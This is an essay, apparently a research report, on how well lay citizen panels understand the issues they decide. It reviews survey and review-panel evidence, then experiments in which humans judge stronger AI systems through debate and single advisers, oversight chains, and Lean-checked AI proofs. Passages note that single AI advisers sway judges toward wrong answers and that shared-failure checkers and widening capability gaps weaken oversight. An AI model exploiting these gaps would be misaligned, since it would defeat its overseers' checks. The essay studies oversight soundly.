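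Ahlstrom-Vij makes Lupia's definition of competence testable by saying that people know enough if knowing more would not have changed their preferences or choices. Researchers can't observe what a person would think if she were better informed, so political scientists estimate it. As Bet On It's *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* explains, they start with a survey that asks about policy and includes a quiz, with questions such as how many senators each state has. They then estimate how opinion varies with quiz scores among people of similar income, education, age and so on, and use this pattern to predict what everyone would say with a perfect score. They call the difference between actual and predicted opinion an information effect.

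In a hypothetical population, 70 percent of people score low on the quiz and 30 percent score high. Forty percent of the low scorers and 60 percent of the high scorers support a new reactor, so overall support is 46 percent. If knowledge explains the whole gap, informed support would be 60 percent, a majority. But the high scorers may also be richer and live further from the site. If the gap shrinks to 5 points among otherwise similar people, the estimate is only 49.5 percent, still short of a majority. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which differences between people the survey recorded.

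The political scientist Scott Althaus applied the method to many survey questions. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), he found that the low level and uneven spread of political knowledge often cause surveys to misrepresent the mix of voices in a society. Knowledge is concentrated in some social groups, so the errors caused by ignorance do not simply average out. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus's later book found an average difference of 6.5 percentage points between actual and fully informed opinion, and correcting for it changed the collective preference on nearly half of the governance questions.

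Effects on elections are smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij cites simulations in which full information would probably have changed the outcome of one in six Canadian elections and two in six Swedish ones. His own model of the 2016 Brexit referendum, based on a survey of about 30,000 people, gives an information effect of 4.3 points, which can easily change the result of a yes-or-no vote.

*Attitudes to biotechnology* (Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw, 2005) extended this kind of estimate to a technology. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) connected it to lay panels by using the statistical method and a deliberative poll on the same people. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across several areas of policy. So the public's knowledge before a panel is often not enough by Ahlstrom-Vij's definition. The quizzes are less useful for judging whether a panelist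 knows enough at the end.

Lupia objects that most quiz questions are trivia that nobody needs in order to vote well. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that correct answers indicate wider knowledge. People who know that Britain's Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation, for example, tend to know a lot of other things about politics, even though that fact alone doesn't make anyone a competent voter. This is a fair defence of the quizzes, but it fails for a test based on a briefing booklet, because a panelist who read a fact the day before may know it without the background knowledge it usually indicates.

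A more direct approach is to check whether a panel's verdict settles as its members learn. In the Danish poll, strong support for continuing screening fell after the video, then partly recovered during a day in which test scores hardly changed, so something other than the tested facts was still changing people's minds. In the American healthcare trial, only the 20-hour panels changed their view of how much weight evidence should have, so a two-hour panel's verdict might have changed with further study. Cobb's null result in the 2008 technology forum is inconclusive on this point because his questions had little bearing on the verdict.

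A verdict that new information doesn't change is not necessarily a good one, either. By Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, someone too stubborn to change their mind always knows enough. *Before and After* (Duffy and Cole, 2005) describes a survey that quizzed British people about topics such as the National Health Service and then gave them the correct answers. Only about a fifth of those who had been wrong were prepared to change their views. Some of the rest may have held opinions that never depended on the correct answer. Others may not have believed it, especially if they thought it came from the government, which people trusted somewhat less as a source.

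Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist quoted in Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, sets a stricter standard by asking what people would prefer if they knew everything, including what they would learn if they could "live out the consequences of each choice". Neither the experts nor the panel meets this standard for a technology that nobody has used yet.

### Can panelists detect a false claim?

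Twenty-two Arizona voters spent four days in August 2016 on a Citizens' Initiative Review of a ballot proposal to legalise recreational marijuana. Such reviews end with a one-page statement for other voters. *Assessment of the 2016 Arizona Citizens’ Initiative Review Pilot on Proposition 205* (Gastil, Reedy and colleagues, 2016) describes how the panelists handled doubtful claims from both campaigns.

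The campaign for legalisation offered economic estimates that seemed inaccurate, so the panelists removed the numbers. The campaign against it claimed that legalisation "will make roads less safe". The panelists had learned that there was no strong evidence of a substantial increase in impaired driving in other states, so they wrote that legalisation "may impact public safety". They also read the proposal themselves to check how far marijuana shops had to be from schools, and found that the minimum was 500 feet from the edge of the school grounds, including playing fields.

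This is better evidence of critical thinking than a quiz score. But in each case the panelists had an opponent, an expert or a document to check the claim against. The organisers of earlier reviews removed one of these checks in 2014, when they stopped inviting neutral background witnesses. Gastil, Knobloch and Richards think some panelists then had trouble resolving contradictory claims from the two campaigns (*Empowering Voters through Better Information*, 2015). None of this shows what a panel would do with a falsehood that all its witnesses believed.

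The Arizona panel's caution also left voters who read its statement without an estimate of how much legal sales might benefit the wider economy. The statement said that a tax on sales could raise over $80 million a year, a figure based on analysis by the state legislature's budget committee. But the panel rejected the campaign's estimates of the wider economic effect without replacing them with better ones, and wrote, without giving any numbers, that legal sales would create "economic opportunities" and jobs. A panel needs much less knowledge to reject a wrong number than to supply the right one.

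It is also uncertain whether the panelists scrutinised both sides equally. Four of the five claims in the statement's consensus section came from the campaign for legalisation, and one came from the panelists. The observers considered the process fair and attributed the imbalance partly to poorly supported claims from the opponents, but they also noticed that some of the most vocal panelists were supporters.

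To measure how well panelists detect falsehoods, a researcher would have to give them a mix of true and false claims and count how many of each they reject. Rejecting eight of ten false claims shows skill if the panel rejects only one of ten true ones, but mere suspicion if it rejects eight of those too. The mock-jury experiments on flawed research came closest to this design, and their participants only partly distinguished flawed research from sound research.

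### Are the panels' statements accurate?

The *2010 Oregon Legislative Report on CIR* evaluated the first two reviews and concluded that the panels' statements were "free of any gross factual errors or logical fallacies". Gastil, Knobloch and Richards later checked the nine statements from 2010 to 2014, sentence by sentence, against the ballot proposal, the evidence the panel had heard, and other public facts and laws. On average, 98.0 percent of sentences contained no factual or legal error, and most of the nine statements had no errors.

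In 2012 an Oregon panel wrongly wrote that 25 cents of every dollar of revenue from private casinos would go to the state lottery. That was the state's whole share, and the lottery would have received 80 percent of it, or 20 cents. Oregon's 2014 statement on labelling genetically modified food, which scored lowest at 91.3 percent, contained a more serious error. It falsely claimed that the proposal would require labels on foods that were not genetically modified, which could easily have changed someone's vote.

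Only half of that panel's members said they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision, fewer than on any of the other four panels that year:

| 2014 panel | Said they had definitely learned enough | Sentences without error |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, GM food labels | 85% | 100% |
| Oregon, primary elections | 84% | 100% |
| Phoenix, pensions | 75% | 96.9% |
| Jackson County, GM seeds | 65% | 97.5% |
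| Oregon, GM food labels | 50% | 91.3% |

The two columns are closely correlated (0.95). With five panels this could be luck, and it doesn't mean that individuals judge their own knowledge well. On the Oregon labelling panel, confusion over the agenda used up much of the time and members had to stay late to finish, which probably affected both figures. Still, self-ratings may be a useful warning that a whole panel is struggling.

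An accuracy score of 98 percent doesn't measure how much the panelists understood. Much of the text began as claims from the campaigns, which panelists selected and edited. In Arizona, the organisers changed "would" to "could" in two places after the panel had gone home. Leaving out an important fact doesn't lower the score, and a vague sentence is less likely to be marked wrong than a precise one. The evaluators also checked statements against what was known at the time, not against what happened later. According to *CIR Statements 2010 2018*, the Oregon panel on mandatory prison sentences warned of "projected expenditures of $238 million over the next 10 years". An evaluator can confirm that projection without knowing whether the state ever spent the money.

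An accurate statement also doesn't determine how a panel votes. In 2014 the Oregon panel voted 11 to 9 against labelling GM food, and the Colorado panel voted 11 to 9 for it. The proposals and evidence differed, but chance alone could have produced the opposite results. If informed opinion is evenly split, the number in favour on a randomly chosen panel of 20 will typically vary by more than two people, so a second panel could easily have reversed either vote.

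### What voters learn from the statements

The largest body of data on these reviews covers the voters who read the panels' statements, not the panelists who wrote them. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 experiments from 2010 to 2018 with 10,872 respondents. In each, researchers randomly chose which voters to show the statement, then gave everyone a true-false test on claims from it. Respondents also rated their confidence, so each answer scored from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right). The 67,120 answers averaged 0.21 among voters who had not seen a statement and 0.55 among those who had.

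*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same data, reports that 44 percent of answers were correct without the statement and about 60 percent with it, but elsewhere puts the gain at about 10 points. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because the pooled percentages mix easy and hard tests and the share of respondents who saw a statement varied between experiments. The average effect within experiments was 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a typical voter from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. This effect is small, but it takes only a page of reading, and the statements did better than the official voter guides.

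Reading the statement significantly improved accuracy on 33 of the 69 claims with enough data and significantly reduced it on three. Chance alone would produce one or two such reductions in 69 tests, and none of the three remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Readers learned nothing measurable about the sentencing proposal, even though its statement contained no errors.

Democrats and Republicans gained about equally, and so did people with more and less education, even though the statements typically required a twelfth-grade reading level. White readers gained slightly more than Asian, Black and Hispanic readers. The share of confident correct answers rose by about 10 points among white readers and 7 among Hispanic readers. Ársælsson and Gastil could not identify the reasons for the difference.

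These experiments show that a panel can pass on useful information to people who never attended, but they provide very little evidence of how well the panelists understood it. A panelist could copy a true claim from a campaign leaflet without understanding it, and readers could still learn from it. The test also covered only claims that were in the panel's statement.

### Questions this depth suits

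Panels are best placed to judge a technology's outcomes when its effects are already well known and the dispute is about how much each one matters. In 2016, researchers convened two-day citizen panels in four Canadian provinces to discuss how to pay for expensive cancer drugs. *Addressing the affordability of cancer drugs* describes such panels as a way to advise on the social and normative side of a decision and to find out which trade-offs people accept. A panelist doesn't need to understand how a drug attacks a tumour to say whether three more months of life justify its price, as long as someone has reliably established that the drug adds three months.

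The measured depth is probably also adequate for choosing between a few options when the same option is best across the whole range of plausible numbers, because a panelist who misjudges a risk by a factor of three will still choose correctly. Panels can also raise concerns that experts have neglected, since panelists don't need numbers to notice that a plan ignores nearby residents.

This depth is not enough when the answer depends on how large the risks and benefits are, as it would for the gene drive. Many people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious ecological damage to prevent thousands of deaths, but many would not accept a 1 in 5 chance. A panel that has learned only that damage is "possible" cannot tell these cases apart, and its verdict may depend on which expert spoke last. This depth is also not enough for technologies so new that all the experts may share a mistake.

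Organisers can avoid part of this problem by asking the panel how many deaths the release would have to prevent, and what chance of ecological damage it would accept in return, rather than asking for a yes or no. Experts then supply the estimates, and the government can revisit the decision without convening a new panel when the estimates change. The Danish researchers collected thresholds like these for screening, but only for later analysis. If an organiser pointed out an apparent conflict between a panelist's thresholds and her recommendation during the meeting, the panelist might be able to resolve it.

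## Experiments in which people judge work by AI that knows more than they do

No lay panel has yet judged a superhuman plan, meaning one from an AI system that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant abilities. The closest measurements come from experiments in which people judged work by a system that was better than they were at a narrower task.

| Subject | Who judges or learns | The AI system's lead | Time | What counts as the right answer |
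|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Lay people recruited online | Knows the field, though the questions are simple | Minutes | The researchers' answer key |
| Chess | Four grandmasters | Would beat them in almost any match | 36 to 48 puzzles each | The system's own choice of move |
| Mathematics | Professional mathematicians | Solved problems that had defeated them, some for decades | Weeks so far, probably years | A proof, which a computer can check |

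### One adviser or two opponents

A government would most naturally use an AI system as an adviser. Researchers call the experimental version of this consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer and a person can question it before deciding. The main alternative is debate, in which two copies of a system defend opposite answers and a person judges between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

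To score the judges, researchers use questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. They usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, which affects what the scores mean. If a judge follows the adviser in a share r of the cases where it is right and a share w of the cases where it is wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - w)$$

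When the adviser is right half the time, a judge who follows 90 percent of its advice, whether right or wrong, scores 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. The test therefore measures whether people can tell good advice from bad. It cannot be used to predict how often a real adviser would mislead them, because if the adviser were right 95 percent of the time, a judge who always agreed would score 95 percent.

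Early experiments had mixed results. In 2022, short debates about reading-comprehension questions did not help judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debate worked better than a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors with a single adviser to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were right less often as a result, which means that w rose more than r in the formula.

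A hidden text is an odd substitute for expertise because a debater can quote from it. Two newer experiments used subjects that the AI systems probably knew more about than the judges did. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. The table gives the judges' accuracy on their own and then with help.

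| Study | Alone → with one adviser | Alone → after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In the newer study, judges chose between a true and a false statement and could not look anything up. One pair concerned the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, which had either produced a record 59 megajoules of energy or never produced any plasma. After choosing, judges either questioned one copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 or read a debate between two copies, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and then they chose again.

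The single adviser persuaded many judges without improving their answers overall. It changed the answers of 34 of the 80 judges, 16 for the better and 18 for the worse, and the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debates changed fewer answers, 23 of 92, but 19 of those changes were for the better, and confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

These groups are small, and the one that read debates started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its rise may be a return to the average. Its final score was 53 out of 92, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in eleven. But two other groups in the study also read debates before going on to a discussion. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48 to 59 percent, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result is still modest, since a group would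 score 59 percent if about one member in six knew the answer and the rest guessed.

The two studies differ on who benefits. Rahman and colleagues found the clearest gains among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues found the largest gains among people who began with a false general belief, for example that nobody has built a working quantum computer. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, while everyone else's rose from 62 to 70 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that sceptics about COVID-19 had spent years defending their views, while hardly anyone is attached to a view about quantum computers.

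The answer key may also contain mistakes. Carro and colleagues based the statements on sources such as NASA, but no subject experts verified them. They counted as true the statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a specialist might well call premature. A judge who rejected it for that reason would have been placed in the group with false beliefs.

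In one condition, which was slightly more like a lay panel, 127 judges read a debate and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes in online groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Among judges who had begun with a false general belief, accuracy stayed at 48 percent while confidence rose from 63 to 68. A real panel talks for days and can question experts, so its discussions may achieve more.

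Majority voting worked better than discussion. The researchers put 216 judges into 72 groups of three, matching judges who had read the same debate, and the majority was right in 62.5 percent of the groups. Condorcet's formula gives almost the same result, 63 percent, for three independent judges who are each right 59 percent of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3 percent.

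These experiments provide little evidence about what happens as the system's lead grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method worked less often as the stronger side improved, though debate held up best. The overseers in those games were AI models, so the rates may not apply to people. The questions Carro and colleagues asked their judges were also much easier than judging a plan. They required specialist knowledge but no long chain of reasoning, and one of the two statements was always true, whereas a panel choosing between two plans may be given two bad ones.

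### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People might judge a superhuman system's work better if the system could first teach them some of what it knows. Researchers have tried such teaching in chess with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and taught some of them to four top grandmasters.

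Chess ratings make it possible to put a number on the difference in ability. If one player's rating is d points below another's, the weaker player can expect to earn this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

AlphaZero has no official rating, but if it would be rated about 600 points above a top grandmaster (a rough guess), the grandmaster would score about 3 percent of the available game points against it.

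AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction among these numbers, which they wrote as a second list, v. They took positions from the line of play AlphaZero preferred, and positions from lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a list v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gave the preferred positions the higher score:

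$$v \cdot z_{\text{preferred}} > v \cdot z_{\text{rejected}}$$

Many of the directions the researchers found were useless for teaching, so they applied two filters. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also required each concept to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games. Each remaining concept was a list of numbers and a set of positions that illustrated it, with no name or explanation.

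The grandmasters first solved puzzles built from these positions. Then they studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations, and finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in all, which would take three to four hours at five minutes a puzzle.

All four grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world, improved by between 6 and 42 percentage points, but they still scored only 42 to 58 percent on the new puzzles. If the final test contained a third of the puzzles, a gain of 6 points is one more correct answer out of 16. No control group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

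A correct move also doesn't prove that the player understood the idea behind it. A grandmaster might choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason, or because the position resembles one he has just seen. Since AlphaZero's choice was the answer key, a player who found a better move would have been marked wrong. That key is reasonable for chess because AlphaZero has won so many games, but a system that proposes a new plan for a country has no comparable record.

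Some of what such systems have learned may be hard to put into human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested how well the internal layers of another grandmaster-strength chess program encode concepts that players use, such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached 85 percent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which drive the program's best play.

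Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". There may be a more mundane explanation, since the later layers only have to produce a move and can discard descriptions of the board they no longer need. Either way, the gains of the four grandmasters suggest that experts can learn at least some unfamiliar ideas from examples. But the grandmasters had spent their lives on chess, and a lay panelist would not start with that advantage.

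### Knowing that a proof is right and knowing why

In mathematics, people can be sure that an AI system is right without having learned anything from it, because they can know that a result is true without knowing why. For example, a computer can check the algebra that proves that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n² (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). Someone who wants to know why can draw a single square, add an L-shaped border of 3 squares, then another of 5, and see that each border makes a larger square. She can then try wrapping layers around a cube and discover that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, which is 4³. Someone who knows only that the first result is true has no particular reason to expect the second.

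Mathematicians are now in this position with hundreds of much harder results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted an internal AI model's work on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The results took an average of about three hours of computing each on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro service. One of them, a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", stunned leading mathematicians, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

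OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

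Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to find the argument illuminating or even read it. This helps because no researcher can personally verify every result, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out. However, Lean does not establish that the theorem it checked is the one people care about.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a misstated theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A beginner might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers". But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would still accept it as meaningful, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

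A mismatch in the other direction, where the Lean code states a weaker theorem than the paper, is more dangerous because a correct proof of the weaker theorem will pass. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code. Among 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily think so.

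So people still have to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof but can still be long. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously enormous theorem, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups in it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warns that a badly done one would probably cause lasting damage.

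Nobody has measured how long it takes to understand these proofs, and the available accounts are mostly predictions. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report by the technology site The Verge, says in its headline that mathematicians will need years to understand the release. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commentator on a social network for mathematicians, passes on another person's forecast that people will eventually read the proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening accounts of them, and that this "will take time". That person also found most of the papers hard to read even for experts. But a colleague asked the AI model Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it, so understanding the proofs may take less time than the difficulty of the originals suggests.

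Specialists can also recognise parts of a proof very quickly. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which appeared two days after the release, Roman Sauer describes finding, in the solutions to two very different problems, a trick he had used himself. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. Recognising a trick is not the same as following a whole proof, and few people in the world could have recognised this one. Even so, the time needed to understand a proof depends on the reader.

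Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 results, they could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI both understand the ideas and apply them.

Researchers could test for this kind of understanding. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) recalls his doctoral research in the 1980s, in which he analysed what programmers said aloud while maintaining software. A similar study could ask mathematicians to adapt a proof to a slightly different problem and record where they got stuck. The same method would suit lay panels. Researchers could change one of a plan's assumptions, ask panelists to adapt the plan, and record where they got stuck.

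### Why a plan for society has no proof checker

Suppose an AI system draws up a detailed plan for releasing gene-drive mosquitoes to reduce malaria. A computer can check parts of the plan, such as the arithmetic in the budget. It could even prove that malaria cases fall by half in the plan's mathematical model of the disease, but it cannot prove that the model matches conditions in the country where the mosquitoes would be released.

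This is a harder version of the problem with statements in Lean. A mathematician can check whether a formal statement matches Fermat's Last Theorem by comparing it with a precise definition. No such definition exists for how mosquitoes, farmers and neighbouring governments will behave, so people have to rely on observations and judgment. The goal is imprecise too. People can test whether malaria deaths fall by half, but whether "the country is better off" depends on people's values, and no program can check whether a panel has weighed those correctly.

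New information can also reveal a flaw in a plan, whereas it can't make a valid proof invalid. A plan can contain only true statements and careful reasoning and still fail because it leaves something out, such as a second mosquito species that spreads the disease once the first has gone. The asbestos jury made this kind of mistake. A checker for plans would have to confirm that nothing important was missing, which means knowing everything that might matter.

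People can still test individual claims, and repeated tests can be powerful under the right conditions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on two quantities, which are how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these are at most a and b, a false claim survives one check with a probability of at most a + b. It survives n independent checks with a probability of at most

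$$(a + b)^n$$

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, five checks reduce the risk from 30 percent to about 0.2 percent. Organisers could estimate a and b for the budget by planting errors and counting how many the panelists find. But nobody knows how often experts fail to catch a false claim of the kind that mosquitoes will not become resistant to the gene drive within 20 years. The checks also aren't independent if the scientists a panel asks all rely on the same laboratory studies.

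A field trial can provide independent evidence, which further opinions cannot. The government might release the mosquitoes on one remote island and count malaria cases there for several years. The results might not apply to the mainland, however, because its ecology may differ and some effects appear only at full scale. Many plans, such as a new constitution or a weapons treaty, cannot be tested in a small trial.

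Debate between AI systems needs no proof checker, so a panel could already use it to judge a plan like the mosquito one. Researchers found that debate raised accuracy, but they could measure this only because they had an answer key. If a panel rejected the mosquito plan after hearing a debate, the country would never see what the plan would have done, so nobody could tell whether the panel was right.

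## How far understanding would fall short for superhuman plans

Suppose a superhuman plan would rid a continent of malaria within fifteen years by combining gene-drive mosquitoes with changes to farming, a vaccination schedule and a treaty among thirty governments. A lay panel has a month to decide whether to recommend it.

### What changes from today's panels

The parts of this plan depend on one another. Vaccination can stop in year nine only if the mosquitoes have declined by then, which depends on whether farmers drain their fields when the treaty requires it. Today's panels face such dependence too, as the British climate assembly did with electric cars and electric heating, but a superhuman plan could involve far more of it, because an AI system can add steps very easily. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that a better generator lets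 one person produce many more plausible pieces of work, while someone still has to check each piece individually. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), AI agents already produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

The plan's outcomes also lie further outside experience, which is another difference of degree. Human experts also make bad predictions in such cases. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the American test of a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, with fallout that exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Much of the excess came from lithium-7, an ingredient they had treated as almost inert.

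Teaching is a different kind of problem, because on every panel so far, some human understood the material and could correct panelists who got it wrong. If the malaria plan rests on an idea that no human has mastered, only the system that wrote the plan, or another like it, could teach that idea. Four grandmasters did learn something from AlphaZero's examples, so this is not hopeless, but no human could tell a panelist whether she had understood the lesson.

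A superhuman plan could also differ in kind from a national climate plan, because it may have parts that no human can vouch for. No single person understands all of a climate plan, but somebody understands each part, and these people can talk to each other. Without such independent experts, a panel would lack the outside checks that the Arizona panelists had.

Other AI systems could partly fill that gap. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, a checker the same size as the model it checked, but from a different model family, detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia questions, stronger checkers did better. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if the checker and the system it checks fail in the same ways, checking can appear to work well while more errors get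 through. A panel that saw two systems agree could not easily tell whether both were right or both had made the same mistake.

A government might also build a chain of AI overseers, each checking one slightly stronger than itself. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well this works from the four oversight games mentioned earlier, in which AI models were the overseers. At a gap of 400 rating points, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent in debate and 9 to 14 percent in the other three games. In chess, a player with that advantage would earn about 91 percent of the points against the weaker player. Success rates fell further for stronger systems.

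### A calculation from the screening scores

The scores from the Danish poll on breast cancer screening give a rough idea of what happens as plans get longer. Suppose a panelist needs n pieces of knowledge to judge a plan and has the i-th with probability pᵢ. If her answers are independent of each other, the chance that she has them all is

$$P(\text{all}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

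Multiplying the final scores that Jensen and colleagues report gives about 20 percent for the nine concepts and about 0.5 percent for the four numbers. So even on a subject with only thirteen tested items, few panelists would get every concept right and almost none would get every number right.

Understanding would fall further short for a longer plan, even if each item were no harder. At the average concept score of 84 percent, a panelist has a 17 percent chance of knowing all of 10 necessary items and a 0.02 percent chance of knowing all of 50. To have an even chance of knowing all 50, she would need a 98.6 percent chance of knowing each one, which is higher than the score on any question in the Danish test.

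This result comes from a model rather than a measurement. The model assumes that answers to different questions are independent, which is probably wrong because someone who studied the video carefully is likely to do well on most of them. The table shows how much this matters when the average score stays at 84 percent.

| Assumption | Knows all 10 | Knows all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are independent | 17% | 0.02% |
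| Half the panelists know each item with 98% probability, the other half with 70% | 42% | 18% |
| The same 84% of panelists know everything | 84% | 84% |

The second row is an invented but plausible case, and its result for 50 items is about a thousand times higher, so 0.02 percent shouldn't be quoted as a forecast. The figure for the nine Danish concepts could likewise be well above 20 percent, but it can't exceed 62 percent, because only 62 percent of panelists knew what a false positive is.

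Other assumptions are also debatable. A panelist may not need to know every item, since many gaps in her knowledge would not change her verdict. But some of the correct answers in the Danish poll were lucky guesses, and the ideas behind a superhuman plan would be harder to understand than overdiagnosis. Longer meetings might not make up the difference, since the extra hours added little to scores in the American healthcare trial.

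As with the small groups at the AI forum, somebody on a panel may know what most members do not. If each of 12 panelists independently has a 25 percent chance of knowing a particular number, close to the Danish average for magnitudes, the chance that at least one of them knows it is

$$1 - 0.75^{12} \approx 97\%$$

For 10 such numbers, the chance that each is known to at least one panelist is 72 percent. For 50, it falls to 20 percent.

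The other panelists also have to recognise who is right. If they do so four times out of five, the panel gets all 10 numbers right only 8 percent of the time, so recognition quickly becomes the bottleneck. That rate may be too high, because a short group discussion did not improve judges' accuracy in the AI debate experiments.

The group figure falls when panelists miss the same things, as twelve people who watched the same video will tend to do. In the extreme case, everyone knows the same quarter of the numbers and nobody knows the rest, so the group figure drops from 97 percent to 25 percent. A panel on a superhuman plan would be exposed to this problem if all its briefings came from one AI system.

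### Is judging a plan easier than making it?

The calculation assumes that judges need a good share of the knowledge that went into a plan. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks they need far less, because in almost every field it is much easier to verify work than to produce it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she could never have had herself. Testing a graphics chip is easier than building one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the simpler example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but which anyone can check once it is finished.

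John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he picked something in his house at random, such as his chair, keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would find that it made his life worse in some way he had never noticed. For example, people hold their necks at an awkward angle to see a badly placed screen without thinking about it, and they don't suspect the screen when their necks hurt hours later. Buyers who don't know what to look for can't reward a better product, so companies have little reason to make one. Wentworth expects that people who delegate work to AI will similarly get plans that are good in the ways they know how to check and bad in others.

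Some of Wentworth's readers replied that this shows only that checking is hard, not that it is harder than making, since finding the faults in a chair is still easier than building a better one. Wentworth answers that a single property can make delegation fail if it is both vital and hard to check. He seems to be right about which comparison matters for a lay panel. Nobody on the panel could have written the malaria plan, so the plan could be easier to judge than to write and still be too hard for a layperson to judge in a month.

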